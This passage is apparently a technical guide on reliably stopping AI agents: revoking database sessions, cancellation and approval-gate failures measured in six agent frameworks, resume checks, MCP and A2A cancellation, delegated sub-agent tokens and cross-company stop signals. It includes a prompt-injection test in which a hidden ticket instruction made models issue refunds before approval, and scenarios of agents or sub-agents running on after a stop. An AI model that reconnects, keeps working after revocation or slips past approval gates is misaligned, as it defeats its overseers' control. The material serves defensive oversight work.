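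If the operator closes a connection first, the agent's software usually opens another, as reliable programs normally do. When an administrator ends a PostgreSQL session, the client receives error 57P01. Llewellyn (2022), in *Is it possible to stop sessions killing eachother when they all authorize*, worried that every client would need code to detect this error and retry. Another participant, Christophe Pettus, replied that clients face the same problem anyway because networks fail and servers crash.

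An operator who closes the agent's session may find a new one a second later, with a different process number. An example in the US military's security guidance for PostgreSQL, as reproduced by STIG Viewer (2024), uses the safer order, first removing the role's right to log in and then disconnecting its sessions.

For a task with an identifier, the full procedure is:

1. List the task's live connections at each service.
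2. Block reconnection by revoking the credentials or disabling the login.
3. Close the connections.
4. List them again, and check the logs for attempts to reconnect.

In PostgreSQL, the view `pg_stat_activity` shows each session's role, start time and application name. If the agent's software uses the Mission's identifier as the application name, the first three steps might look like this:

```sql
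SELECT pid, usename, application_name, backend_start
FROM pg_stat_activity
WHERE application_name = 'msn_Jt5wQ0cXe7RbUa2LkM9z'
   OR usename = 'invoice_agent';

ALTER ROLE invoice_agent NOLOGIN;

SELECT pid, pg_terminate_backend(pid, 5000)
FROM pg_stat_activity
WHERE usename = 'invoice_agent';
```

The first query also searches by role because the client sets its own application name and could change or omit it. A separate role for each agent, or even each task, is a more reliable tag. If several programs share the role, the second command prevents all of them from reconnecting and the third disconnects them.

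A shared connection pool makes tagging harder because different programs take turns using the same few connections. The pool has to update the tag each time it assigns a connection, and the operator has to stop the pool from serving the task. Otherwise the pool may give the agent another connection.

The number 5000 in the last command makes PostgreSQL wait up to five seconds for each session to end. Without it, according to PostgreSQL Tutorial, the function returns "true" once it has sent the signal, whether or not the session has ended. PostgreSQL undoes any transaction the session had not committed, but committed changes remain.

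The second listing catches a connection that the agent opened just before the block. *PostgreSQL 11 Administration Cookbook* (Riggs, Ciolli and colleagues, 2019) gives a convenient query for disconnecting every session whose role can no longer log in.

As with a rejected refresh token, a refused login at 12:03 means some program is still running. A successful login means the agent has another account or somebody has undone the block. On AWS, the operator should look in the database's own log, because CloudTrail and CloudWatch don't record logins that use the 15-minute tokens.

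### Limiting how long a connection can last

A company can also configure its systems to end connections without an operator having to find them, for example by setting a maximum connection age. If the limit is A and a connection's age is a when the order to stop arrives, the connection lasts at most another A − a. The longest delay is A, for a connection opened just before the block.

Like a short token lifetime, an age limit doesn't stop an agent that can still renew its access, in this case by reconnecting.

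PostgreSQL has no setting for maximum connection age, so a connection pool usually enforces a limit, or a scheduled job can close sessions with old start times. Some pools, including HikariCP, a widely used Java pool, never retire a connection while a program is using it. An agent that borrows a connection and doesn't return it could therefore exceed any age limit set in such a pool.

The other way is to recheck at intervals. If the service checks the task's state every i minutes, the longest delay is i + p + r, where p is again the time for the revocation to spread and r is the time to get an answer. An operation already in progress may add to this. Checking before each consequential operation reduces the longest delay to p + r and is usually the best choice for payments.

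Frequent checks can use a lot of computing resources. When Awekar suggested checking OAuth tokens as PostgreSQL ran each command, another developer, Daniel Gustafsson, called this "too expensive and invasive", according to the discussion in Awekar (2026), *[OAuth2] Infrastructure for tracking token expiry time*. If 1,000 connections each carry 100 commands per second, checking every command means 100,000 checks per second, but checking each connection every five minutes means only about three per second.

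Awekar's later design therefore uses a timer, set by default to 60 seconds, though an administrator has to turn the feature on. In July 2026 the PostgreSQL project listed Awekar's proposal as needing review, with version 20 as the target. Three details matter for stopping an agent:

- The code in Awekar (2026), *Add continuous credential validation framework*, checks whether the role still exists and has passed its end date, but not whether it has lost the right to log in. An operator would also need to set the end date to a time in the past.
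- The check runs between commands, so a query that takes 20 minutes can finish. An idle session stays open until its next command, which the database then rejects. An operator who still sees the session listed shouldn't assume that the check has failed.
- For OAuth logins, an add-on module decides whether the token is still good. A module that looks only at the expiry date would miss a revocation.

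Even checking only for token expiry would indirectly tie the database session to the Mission. With five-minute tokens and a 60-second timer, each session would end within about six minutes of the last token's issue, unless a command was still running. The agent would then need a new token, which the authorization server would refuse to issue for a stopped task. But sessions for active tasks would also drop every few minutes, and any transaction in progress would have to start again.

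PostgreSQL developers have also discussed a gentler method, in which the server sends a "GoAway" message asking the client to disconnect. One participant in *Periodic authorization expiration checks using GoAway message* supported this but also wanted a hard timeout. An operator stopping a faulty agent would need the timeout because the agent's software might ignore the message.

Suppose a shared pool has kept the invoice agent's connection open since 10:30, so a leftover helper program can still use it after the agent's process ends at noon. The connection is then 90 minutes old, so a four-hour limit lets it stay open for another 150 minutes. The table again assumes p and r add up to two seconds and the operator has blocked reconnection.

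| Control on the connection | Latest time it could accept a new command |
|---|---|
| None | No fixed end |
| Maximum age of four hours | 14:30:00 |
| Check of the task's state every five minutes | 12:05:02 |
| Check before each consequential operation | 12:00:02 for those operations |

If the helper program changed one database record every ten seconds, it could make 900 changes before the four-hour limit took effect, but only about 30 with the five-minute check. The age limit is still a useful backup because it closes connections that a faulty check misses.

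## Sub-agents, background jobs and cancelled runs

A leftover helper program can use an open database connection only because it kept running after the agent's process ended. Agents start many tasks like this, and most can continue after the agent stops.

| Work | Where it runs | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Worker thread | Inside the agent's process | Killing that process |
| Child process | On the same machine | Killing its process group or the whole container |
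| Retry | In the program that made the failed request | Ending that program |
| Queued job | In a worker program, often on another machine | Deleting the job before a worker takes it |
| Timer | In a scheduler | Deleting the schedule entry |
| Sub-agent | In its own process, sometimes at another company | Stopping it separately, or cutting off its access |

A thread is a line of execution within a program. Python software often runs a slow call, such as a payment request, on a worker thread so that the rest of the program can continue. If somebody cancels the run, the software can stop waiting for the thread, but Python has no safe way to kill it, so the call finishes. A child process is a separate program that the agent started, such as a shell script, and on Linux it normally keeps running after the agent's process ends.

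Many job queues keep a message until a worker confirms that it has finished the job. If an operator kills the worker halfway through a payment, the queue treats this as a crash and gives the message to another worker. This protects payments from crashes, but killing a worker can therefore delay a payment without preventing it.

A program may also treat a revoked credential as a temporary fault and keep retrying for hours. If somebody then restores the agent's access for a different task, the old request can succeed.

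### What cancelling does in six agent frameworks

Developers usually build agents with a framework, a software library that provides controls such as cancellation, timeouts and approval gates, which pause the run before a sensitive action until a person approves or rejects it. In July 2026, Khan tested these controls in six open-source frameworks.

Khan's tests used small workflows in which ordinary functions replaced the AI model, because the framework determines what happens after a pause or a cancellation and a model would only add randomness. Each simulated action added a line to a log when it took effect, so the log showed when each action happened and how many times. Khan decided in advance what would count as a failure and got the same results in at least three separate environments.

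The tests found four kinds of failure:

- **An action runs during an approval pause.** Suppose an agent asks for approval on one branch of its workflow and emails a supplier on another. The gate pauses only its own branch, so the email goes out before the manager answers. Reacting faster wouldn't help, because the action finishes before the framework is ready to receive a decision.
- **An action runs twice.** Some frameworks resume by running the interrupted step again from its start. If the step sent an email and then asked for approval, approving it sends a second email.
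- **An action lands after cancellation.** The framework reports that it has cancelled the run, but a worker thread completes the action anyway.
- **An action lands after a timeout.** The caller learns that the time limit has passed, and the action takes effect later.

| Framework and version | Acts during an approval pause | Repeats an action on resume | Acts after cancellation | Acts after a reported timeout |
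|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows (core 0.14.23) | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework (core 1.10.0) | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | No |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | Has no gate before actions | Not tested | Yes | No, but see below |
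| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Whether cancellation works can depend on implementation details that an operator never sees. LangGraph, Microsoft's framework and OpenAI's all cancelled the same action cleanly when it ran as asynchronous Python code, which pauses at points where the framework can interrupt it. LangGraph.js, the JavaScript version of LangGraph, failed to cancel it even when the code was asynchronous, because nothing can interrupt a JavaScript promise (an operation whose result arrives later).

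The frameworks also handled timeouts differently. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no time limit of their own for a run, so Khan set one in the surrounding program. OpenAI's kit doesn't allow a time limit on a tool it can't interrupt, which is inconvenient but avoids implying that the tool would stop. CrewAI kept the caller waiting past the deadline and reported the timeout only after the late action had taken effect.

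Khan ran most of the same tests on Temporal, a system that records each completed step so that work can survive a crash. Temporal didn't repeat the completed action on resume. An action on a parallel branch still ran during the approval wait, though Temporal doesn't claim in its documentation to prevent this. Cancellation worked only if the action regularly reported back to Temporal, because an action receives the cancellation when it reports back. Adopting such a system to make agents more reliable won't necessarily make them easier to stop.

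#### Where to put the approval gate

To find out which actions still run during a pause, Khan generated 1,000 random workflows and ran them on LangGraph. All 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the gate, but on a different branch, ran during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps did, nor did any of the 363 actions after the gate on its own branch.

An approval gate protects only the actions that come after it on the same branch, not those on parallel branches, so each dangerous action needs its own gate immediately before it.

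#### How often models trigger the failure

An action can run despite an approval pause only if the agent's plan places it alongside the action that needs approval. This happens when a model requests both in the same turn. Khan connected four models to LangGraph and gave them three tasks that had often produced this pattern in earlier tests.

| Model | Runs | Runs in which an action escaped the pause |
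|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 300 | 133 (44%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 300 | 56 (19%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 300 | 26 (9%) |
| DeepSeek | 300 | 0 |
| Total | 1,200 | 215 (18%) |

Every run in which the model made the combined request led to an escaped action. This was largely expected, because the test workflow put the approval pause on one branch and the sensitive action on another, and Khan acknowledges that the earlier tests predicted it. The frequency of the combined request is more informative. On a broader set of ten tasks, GPT-4o made it in 14% of runs and Claude in 4%. When Khan sent the same actions through SoundGate, a separate gate built for the study, none escaped.

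Everyday tasks produced the pattern much less often. Khan also ran GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for shops and airlines. In the 71 turns where a model requested at least one action that would need approval, it never requested a harmless lookup in the same turn. The models tended to look things up in parallel and then act one step at a time. However, in nine of the 52 turns where GPT-4o requested an action needing approval, it requested two or more together, which could let one run while a person was still considering another.

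Whether a model requests several actions at once seems to depend heavily on the task. When Khan gave GPT-4o five tasks that each required two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying the team, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. Paying an invoice and emailing the supplier is the same kind of task.

An attacker can also cause the pattern. Khan hid an instruction to issue a refund in a customer's support ticket. GPT-4o requested the refund alongside harmless lookups in 95 of 100 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in 7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. In all 121 of these runs, the refund went out before anyone could reject it.

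These rates may not apply to newer models, but the framework failures don't depend on the model. Framework updates may have fixed some of these failures, and Khan tested more than one release only for LangGraph. The study also left out closed, hosted agent platforms because outsiders can't install the measuring code on them. A company that uses one could run a similar test by starting a slow, harmless action, cancelling the run, and checking whether the action still happens.

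### Resuming after approval has ended

The session that a harness saves for crash recovery can include credentials, tool connections, the conversation, remaining steps, files, and references to queued jobs and sub-agents. None of this shows whether anyone still wants the work done.

In an essay on agent sessions, McGuinness describes a coding agent that has approval to add a new login method before a release freeze. The agent starts a sub-agent to repair failing tests and opens a pull request, a proposed change to the code. A reviewer then finds a risky database change, freezes the branch and revokes the agent's approval in the company's governance system, which the harness never checks. The next morning the session resumes, the sub-agent finishes its retries, and the agent updates the pull request.

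McGuinness argues that it is worse to keep an agent's authority in a saved session than in a token. Each time a token expires, the authorization server can refuse to issue a new one, but engineers design sessions to avoid this kind of interruption. A harness that is better at recovering from crashes will also more reliably restart work that somebody meant to stop.

The repair is to treat each resume as a new decision:

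1. The harness restores the files and the list of steps but doesn't start any work.
2. It reads the task's identifier from the saved session.
3. It asks whoever holds the task record whether the task is still active and whether the next step is within its limits.
4. If both answers are yes, it renews the tokens and continues.
5. If either answer is no, it cancels the queued work and interrupts the sub-agents. It keeps the session so that people can inspect it, but takes no further action.

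A harness that gets no answer should wait, for the same reason a service should refuse a payment when it can't check a token. The harness also can't rely on an "approved" flag in the saved session, since the flag may have been saved before the revocation.

McGuinness counts moving to another machine, refreshing a token and retrying a sub-agent as kinds of resume, along with a full restart. A harness that checks only when its main process starts could miss a sub-agent that retries every ten minutes.

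A company needs both the harness's check and the authorization server's refusal to issue tokens. The check depends on the harness's own code, so an outdated or faulty harness may skip it. The refusal is harder to avoid, but it doesn't remove queued jobs or stop local programs.

### Cancelling work at another service

An agent may also have delegated some of its work to another service or another company's agent. The two main open protocols for this let the caller request cancellation, but neither guarantees that the work will stop.

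#### MCP

Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, covers ordinary requests that are still in progress. For tools on the agent's own machine, the client sends a cancellation notice with the request's number. For tools reached over the web, the client closes the response stream, and the server must treat any disconnection as a cancellation. Killing an agent's process therefore cancels its open web requests, unless another program is holding the connections.

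The server should then stop working on the request, but it may ignore the cancellation if the work is already finished or can't be cancelled. It doesn't report which of these happened. Under the specification, servers should not answer a cancelled request and clients should ignore any answer that arrives late, so the agent's log might show a cancelled payment while the payment service shows a completed one.

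Even when a server honors the notice, the tool may keep running. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* guide for Ruby developers explains that the software doesn't forcibly end a tool. A long-running tool has to check repeatedly whether the request has been cancelled, and if its developer forgot this check, it runs to the end.

Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* describes an optional extension for long jobs. The server answers the agent's request immediately with a task identifier and continues the work in the background. (An MCP task is a single tool call, so one Mission could have hundreds of them.) Since the original request is already complete, disconnecting no longer cancels the work. To cancel it, the client has to send a separate `tasks/cancel` command.

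The server must acknowledge this command but does not have to stop the work. The task's status may remain "working" after the acknowledgement and may later change to "completed". The extension also allows the client to delete all its data about the task as soon as it sends the command.

A program that no longer needs the result can reasonably delete that information, but an operator should keep the identifier and continue checking the status. "Completed" means the work finished despite the cancellation. "Cancelled" is a better result, although the tool may have taken some actions before it stopped. An operator can conclude very little from a missing task, because servers may delete a task's record once its storage period ends.

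#### A2A

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard that agents from different vendors use to give each other work. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, now at version 1.0.0, includes a Cancel Task operation and an error, `TaskNotCancelableError`, for tasks that cannot be cancelled in their current state.

This error is useful because the operator then knows to try something else, such as revoking the other agent's access. A success response is harder to interpret. Google Cloud's *Method* page for its version of the cancel command says callers should expect no more updates about the task, "if supported". When the updates stop, the operator loses a source of information without knowing whether the work has ended.

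A2A also lets agents cooperate without revealing their plans or tools to each other. If the other company's agent has passed part of the work to a third agent, the operator may not know the third agent exists. The operator therefore needs written confirmation from the other company that it has stopped everything it started for the task.

### Giving sub-agents their own tokens

A sub-agent often inherits its parent's session, including the parent's credentials and tool connections. No server authorizes the sub-agent separately, so no server can narrow or withdraw its access separately. Revoking the shared credential also cuts off the parent.

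McGuinness's draft includes an optional alternative. The sub-agent gets its own token through a token exchange, in which the parent's access token serves as evidence of the authority it is passing on. McGuinness sets three main conditions:

- **Permissions can only narrow.** The new token can't allow any service or action that the parent's token doesn't. It must keep every limit in the parent's token, such as a $500 maximum, or make it stricter.
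- **Each sub-agent has its own cryptographic key.** The sub-agent proves that it holds the key when it requests and uses the token, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. An operator can also revoke one sub-agent's credential without affecting the others.
- **The Mission must be active.** The authorization server applies its usual check to every exchange, so sub-agents lose the ability to get new tokens when their parent does.

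By default, an agent can't delegate any permission at all. The Mission has to allow it for each entry in its list of permissions, and can also limit who may receive the permission and how many times agents may pass it on. The invoice Mission shown earlier has a single entry for both reading invoices and posting adjustments. To let sub-agents read invoices but never post adjustments, the company would split the entry in two and allow delegation only for reading:

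```json
{ "type": "mission_resource_access",
  "resource": "https://accounts.company.example",
  "actions": ["invoices.read"],
  "delegation": {
    "max_depth": 1,
    "allowed_delegates": [{ "sub": "delivery-matcher" }]
  } }
```

A depth of 1 allows the invoice agent to delegate to the sub-agent but prevents the sub-agent from delegating further. The sub-agent's token would then include these fields, among others:

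```json
{
  "client_id": "invoice-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "delivery-matcher", "sub_profile": "ai_agent" },
  "cnf": { "jkt": "0ZcO..." },
  "mission": { "id": "msn_Jt5wQ0cXe7RbUa2LkM9z" }
}
```

The `client_id` field still names the approved parent, and `act` names the sub-agent that is using the token. A service that logs only `client_id` would attribute the sub-agent's requests to the parent. An operator who had stopped the invoice agent might then search for a copy of it that was still running, while the sub-agent continued to run. McGuinness therefore requires services to read `act` when identifying who is making a request.

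This part of the draft relies on another individual draft for the format of `act`, so it may take longer than the rest to reach products.

### When a parent task ends

Sub-agents that work under their parent's Mission need no special rule, because they share a single record. A rule may be needed when a sub-agent has its own record, which a company might want so that it can end the smaller task separately.

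McGuinness proposes that such a child Mission have strictly fewer permissions than its parent, expire no later than its parent, and end when somebody revokes the parent. The core draft doesn't implement these rules, but it allows companion profiles to add a field that links a record to its parent.

To apply the last rule, a server could either revoke every child when someone revokes the parent or check the parent each time a child requests a token. The first method can miss a child that an agent creates during the revocation, so the server should mark the parent as revoked and block new children before it looks for existing ones. The second method avoids this problem but requires more lookups. For a child three levels below the original task, the server has to check four records.

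A parent can end for reasons other than revocation, and the right treatment of the child depends on the reason. An individual draft on delegation among agents, posted at the IETF, defines seven classes of revocation trigger with their own rules for how far each one spreads, and version 04 adds an eighth. A simpler set of rules would cover most companies:

| What happened to the parent | What the child should do |
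|---|---|
| Someone revoked its task | Stop |
| Its task reached the end date | Stop, since its own end date can't be later |
| It finished its work | Stop, unless a person approved the remaining work separately |
| Its process crashed | Continue while the task is active |

The crash is the exception because it doesn't change what the person approved, and stopping the sub-agent would lose useful work. But a sub-agent that always continued when its parent disappeared would also keep running after an engineer deliberately killed the parent. The sub-agent can only tell a crash from a deliberate kill by checking the task record, so an engineer who wants the work to end must revoke the Mission as well as kill the process.

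Work may also continue if it has independent approval. Suppose the invoice agent asks another agent to check a supplier's new bank details, and the fraud team has separately approved the same check. When the finance manager revokes the invoice Mission, the check can continue for the fraud team, but only with tokens from the fraud team's Mission. Otherwise, any sub-agent could avoid a stop by claiming that somebody else still needed its work.

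### The invoice agent's sub-agent and queued payment

At 12:00 the finance manager revokes the invoice Mission and an engineer kills the agent's process, but the sub-agent keeps running. If it received a five-minute delegated token at 11:59, it can read invoices until 12:04 if the accounting system checks tokens offline, or until 12:01:02 with the 60-second cache from the earlier example. After that, the server refuses to issue it a new token. Without a Mission, a sub-agent that had inherited the parent's refresh token could have continued until 17:00.

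The sub-agent is still running at 12:05, even though it can't reach the accounting system. If the company's job queue accepts jobs from any internal program, the sub-agent could add a new payment there. The operator should kill the sub-agent before cleaning up the queue, then check the queue again for any jobs that arrived in the meantime.

The outcome for the 12:20 payment depends on when somebody cancels it:

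| Time of cancellation | State of the job | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 12:05 | Waiting in the queue | The operator deletes it, and no payment goes out |
| 12:20:01 | The worker has sent the payment request | The worker may report a cancellation, but the payment can still go through |
| 12:21 | The worker's request has timed out | The payment may have gone through, and a retry could pay the supplier twice |

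In the last case, the operator should cancel the retry first and then check with the payment service whether the payment went through. The worker's log can't show this, because it records only that no response came.

An automatic restart could even help if the harness checks the Mission before it does anything else. Suppose it restarts at 12:10, after the manager has revoked the task. The harness sees the revocation, looks up the payment job in its saved session, and deletes the job ten minutes before the worker would have run it. Without the check, the harness would try to continue the morning's work, fail to get a token, and leave the payment in the queue.

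## Sending a stop to other providers

The customer-records provider keeps accepting the invoice agent's token until 12:50 because nobody has told it that the finance manager ended the task at noon. In the example so far, the company's own authorization server issued the token, so the provider could ask the company about it. But many outside providers run their own authorization servers and accept only tokens from those servers. The company can't revoke these tokens, and the provider has no task record to check.

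### How authority crosses to another company

In McGuinness's design, the company's server vouches for the agent and the provider's server issues the token. McGuinness (2026), in *Mission-Bound OAuth Extensions*, describes the exchange, which works like this:

1. The agent asks the company's authorization server for an assertion, a short-lived signed statement addressed to the provider's authorization server.
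2. The company's server checks that the Mission is active and issues the assertion. McGuinness recommends a maximum lifetime of 300 seconds.
3. The agent presents the assertion to the provider's server.
4. The provider's server checks the signature, decides whether it trusts the company's server, and applies its own rules about what the agent may do.
5. The provider's server issues its own access token, which includes the Mission's identifier and the address of the server that holds the record.

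Revoking the Mission blocks only step 2. An agent that collected an assertion just before noon can exchange it until almost 12:05, and a 60-minute token issued then works until almost 13:05. Without a refresh token, the longest delay is therefore the assertion's lifetime plus the lifetime of the provider's token. A refresh token could make the delay much longer, because the agent could renew its access without going back to the company. The provider should instead require a new assertion for each new token.

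McGuinness's July 2026 draft covers only one such crossing. If the provider passes part of the work to a third company, the proposal does not yet include a way to carry the Mission to that company.

McGuinness, in *Mission-Bound OAuth*, an earlier description of the design, compares what the two servers can know after the exchange:

| Question | Company's server, which holds the record | Provider's server, with only the assertion |
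|---|---|---|
| Is the task still active? | Knows | May have outdated information |
| Is this the approved agent? | Checks the Mission record | Relies on what the assertion contains |
| Has the agent delegated too many times? | Can enforce the limit | Can't enforce the limit |
| What are the task's full permissions? | Knows | Knows only the part in the assertion |
| Has someone revoked or suspended the task? | Sees the change at once, apart from any caching | Doesn't see it without a live connection |
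| Is one agent misusing another's token? | Checks against the full record | Checks against limited information |

McGuinness requires a live source of information for any deployment that must verify agents across companies while the agents are working. Without one, the provider's knowledge is "best-effort".

McGuinness's *Why a Mission Authority Server* describes a design in which the provider's authorization server checks the Mission's current status before it issues a token. An agent with an unused assertion would then be refused a token after noon. But this check can't stop the token issued at 11:50. To stop that one, the provider has to check again while the token is in use, or the company has to send the provider a message.

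### Shared Signals and the session-revoked event

The main standards for such messages are the Shared Signals Framework, which defines how companies exchange security events, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), which defines some of those events. Members of the OpenID Foundation approved both as final specifications in September 2025. Any company can implement them, unlike Microsoft's Continuous Access Evaluation feature.

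*OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025) calls the sender a transmitter. The sender and the receiver set up a stream for particular types of event. Some senders include every relevant user or agent by default, while others send events only about those the receiver has added. With the second kind of sender, a provider that never added the invoice agent to the stream would receive no events about it at noon, even though the connection worked.

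The sender signs each event so the receiver can verify where it came from. With push delivery, the sender posts the event to an address the receiver has chosen. With poll delivery, the receiver collects waiting events from the sender, so the time between collections adds to the delay.

Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, define the event most relevant to stopping an agent, called session-revoked. The company might send this one, shown with invented values:

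```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "jti": "evt-7731",
  "iat": 1796644802,
  "aud": "https://login.provider.example",
  "txn": "stop-0412",
  "sub_id": {
    "format": "complex",
    "session": { "format": "opaque", "id": "sess-88f1" }
  },
  "events": {
    "https://schemas.openid.net/secevent/caep/event-type/session-revoked": {
      "event_timestamp": 1796644800
    }
  }
}
```

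The `event_timestamp` is the time of the revocation, here noon, and `iat` is the time the sender created the message, two seconds later. In the specification's examples, the gap is 168 seconds. An operator who measures the stop delay from `iat` would leave out this gap. The `txn` value identifies the underlying cause, so if the company sends events to three providers, it can use the same value in all three and later search every log for it.

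#### What an acknowledgement proves

A receiver acknowledges a pushed event with HTTP code 202, "Accepted". If it polls for events instead, it acknowledges them by listing their identifiers. Either reply confirms that the receiver got the event, but the sender still can't tell whether the receiver has ended a session.

Tulshibagwale and colleagues let each deployment decide how to treat an event, whether as useful information, an order it must enforce, or something in between. A provider could acknowledge the company's event at 12:00:03, log it, and keep accepting the agent's token until 12:50 without violating the standard. The company therefore needs evidence beyond the acknowledgment to show that the provider has stopped accepting the token.

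#### Naming the task

The session-revoked event has no standard field for a task. Its subject can be a user, device, session, application, customer account, organizational unit or group, or a combination of these. To name the exact session, the company needs the provider's identifier for it. The provider could send this identifier in a CAEP session-established event when the agent first connects, using a stream that runs from the provider to the company.

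Without the session identifier, the company has to describe the session by its other properties, and the revocation applies to every session that matches. Naming the finance manager would end all of the manager's sessions at the provider, much as Parecki's global revocation would. Naming both the manager and the invoice agent is narrower, but it would still end any other task the agent is doing for the manager.

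The framework allows extra fields in a subject, so the company could add the Mission's identifier. If the provider's software doesn't recognize the new field, it may ignore it and match only the other fields, which could log the manager out everywhere. The company can prevent this by declaring the field critical, but a receiver must discard an event that has a critical field it can't process, so the agent would keep working. The companies need to test the field together before they rely on it.

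McGuinness proposes a standard solution in an optional companion draft, *Mission Lifecycle Signals*, which defines Shared Signals events for changes in a Mission's state. The IETF draft *WIMSE Authorization Evidence* (2026) links the states of a signed permit to Shared Signals events. Another, *Revocation Statement* (2026), defines a small signed record of a revocation that another company can verify without contacting the server that issued it. The record is easy to pass along, but a service that never receives it has no reason to reject the agent.

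### Who supports the standards

Support so far comes mostly from companies that sell identity and device-management software. The OpenID Foundation's *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP* (2025) reports the first test against the final specifications, held in California in October 2025. The results cover eight implementations: two from SGNL and one each from Google, IBM, Jamf, Okta, Omnissa and SailPoint. Okta's product and one of SGNL's passed as both sender and receiver using push delivery. Jamf's and Omnissa's passed only as senders.

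The test is good evidence that products from different vendors can exchange the events. The published results don't include how quickly receivers ended sessions or whether they closed open connections. For the invoice agent, the stop has to reach the customer-records provider, which is an ordinary business service, and no service of that kind took part in the test.

According to SailPoint's *Managing Transmitters*, an administrator can set the product to send session-revoked automatically whenever a person's record enters a chosen state, which could be the state for departed employees. In the earlier case of the manager who left during a three-week vendor project, this could notify outside services of the departure the same day, but they would still have to recognize the agent's sessions as the manager's.

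Companies also need to agree on which optional parts of the standards to support. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026) specifies a common set, including how to authorize access to a stream, but it is not yet final. The OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026) announced a review in July, but in September the working group decided to revise the text and restart the review. The new reviews will take at least 75 days once the revision is ready. Until then, a buyer can ask for results from the OpenID Foundation's open-source conformance tests, which cover Shared Signals.

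### What a stop signal needs

The standards leave much of the agreement between sender and receiver up to the companies, which can work it out by considering how the noon stop could fail.

#### The task, the sender and the action

The companies need a shared identifier for each task, such as the Mission identifier in the provider's token, so that they can end one task without ending the manager's others. The provider should store the identifier with the issuer's address, since two customers could use the same identifier for different tasks.

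A shared identifier reduces privacy, because two providers that see it can tell they are working on the same task. *Mission-Bound OAuth Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) allows a different identifier for each provider, but the company then has to put the right one in each message. The July draft uses a single identifier so that auditors can connect the records and leaves separate ones to future work.

The provider must also check that the sender has the right to stop this task. Receivers already have to confirm that an event's issuer matches the stream it arrived on. But the provider may have streams from hundreds of customers, and any of them could pass that check with a correctly signed event about the invoice company's Mission. The provider should accept a stop only from the server that issued the Mission or from a sender that server has authorized.

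Then the two companies have to agree on what the provider will do when it receives a stop. If the provider's login system ends the agent's session but its records service checks tokens offline, the login team sees a successful revocation while the agent keeps updating records. A useful agreement would require the provider to refuse requests for new tokens under the Mission, reject existing ones, close open connections and delete queued jobs.

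#### Messages in the wrong order

Suppose the companies support pausing. The manager pauses the task at 11:50, resumes it at 11:55 and revokes it at 12:00. The "resumed" message fails on the first attempt, and the sender delivers it at 12:03. A provider that applies messages in the order they arrive would let the agent start work again.

The provider can prevent this by treating revocation as final, as McGuinness's Mission does. For pauses, each message should also contain a number that the record's holder increases with every change, so the provider can ignore any message with a lower number than the last one it applied. Timestamps are less reliable because CAEP makes `event_timestamp` optional for session-revoked and two changes can happen in the same second.

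The stop can also reach a provider before there is a token to cancel. Suppose the agent collects an assertion at 11:59. The stop arrives at 12:00:40, and the provider finds no token under that Mission, so it does nothing. At 12:02 the agent presents the assertion and receives a token that lasts until 13:02. To prevent this, the provider should record the Mission as stopped even when there is nothing to cancel. It should keep that record at least until every assertion issued before noon has expired, which here means 12:05 plus any clock leeway, though keeping it until the Mission's end date is safer.

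#### Lost messages and deadlines

The sender should resend a stop until the provider acknowledges it. Duplicates are harmless because ending a stopped task again changes nothing. Shared Signals events have no expiry date, so a stop remains valid however late it arrives.

A message can also be lost after the acknowledgement. If the provider replies "Accepted" and its server crashes before acting on the message, the sender has no reason to try again. The provider should save the event to permanent storage before it replies.

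The two companies should also agree on how quickly the provider must act, perhaps within 60 seconds of receipt, because a provider that processes its events once a night would otherwise meet all the requirements so far. The sender needs its own time limit. If it receives no acknowledgement within, say, 30 seconds, it alerts the operator, who can telephone the provider while the sender keeps trying.

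#### When no message comes

A broken stream looks the same to the provider as one with no messages to send. The framework includes a verification event for testing a stream, but a successful test shows only that messages can get through, not that a particular task is still active.

The safest default is to give the agent short-lived permissions that it has to renew. If the provider issues five-minute tokens and no refresh tokens, the agent needs a new assertion about 12 times an hour. The company's authorization server refuses to issue one after noon, so the agent loses access even if the provider never receives a stop message. As with other short-lived tokens, an outage at that server also interrupts valid work, here usually within about ten minutes.

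The table gives the latest time the provider could accept the agent's token, again assuming that a message takes 40 seconds and that the agent collected a five-minute assertion just before noon.

| Lifetime of the provider's tokens | Stop message arrives | Stop message never arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 12:00:40 | 13:05 |
| 5 minutes | 12:00:40 | 12:10 |

Shortening the assertion to one minute would reduce the last figure to 12:06. Token lifetimes make no difference when everything works, so a vendor's demonstration may not show which arrangement a company is buying. The company should ask the vendor to repeat the demonstration with the stream disconnected.

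### When two customers share an agent

Suppose the provider also runs an agent that checks suppliers' addresses, and both the invoice agent and another customer's agent send it work. At noon the company wants its own checks to end. If the provider stops the address checker, the other customer loses valid work. Cutting off everything under the finance manager's name would again interrupt the payroll agent.

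*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) proposes withdrawing the single delegation from the invoice agent to the address checker. It models agents as points on a graph and each delegation as an arrow, or edge, from the agent that gives authority to the agent that receives it. An agent keeps its authority while at least one path of valid delegations leads to it from a trusted starting point, called a root. Here each customer has its own root.

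Let G be the whole graph, e the withdrawn delegation, and reach(G) the set of agents with a path from a root. The agents that should lose authority are:

T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

An agent loses authority if it had a path before the withdrawal and has none after it. Suppose the invoice agent (A) and the other customer's agent (B) both use the address checker (C), and a mail-sending agent (D) works only for C. If the company withdraws A → C, both C and D keep their authority because they still have a path through B. A common alternative, which Liu and colleagues call a tree cascade, would revoke C and everything below it, ending B's work.

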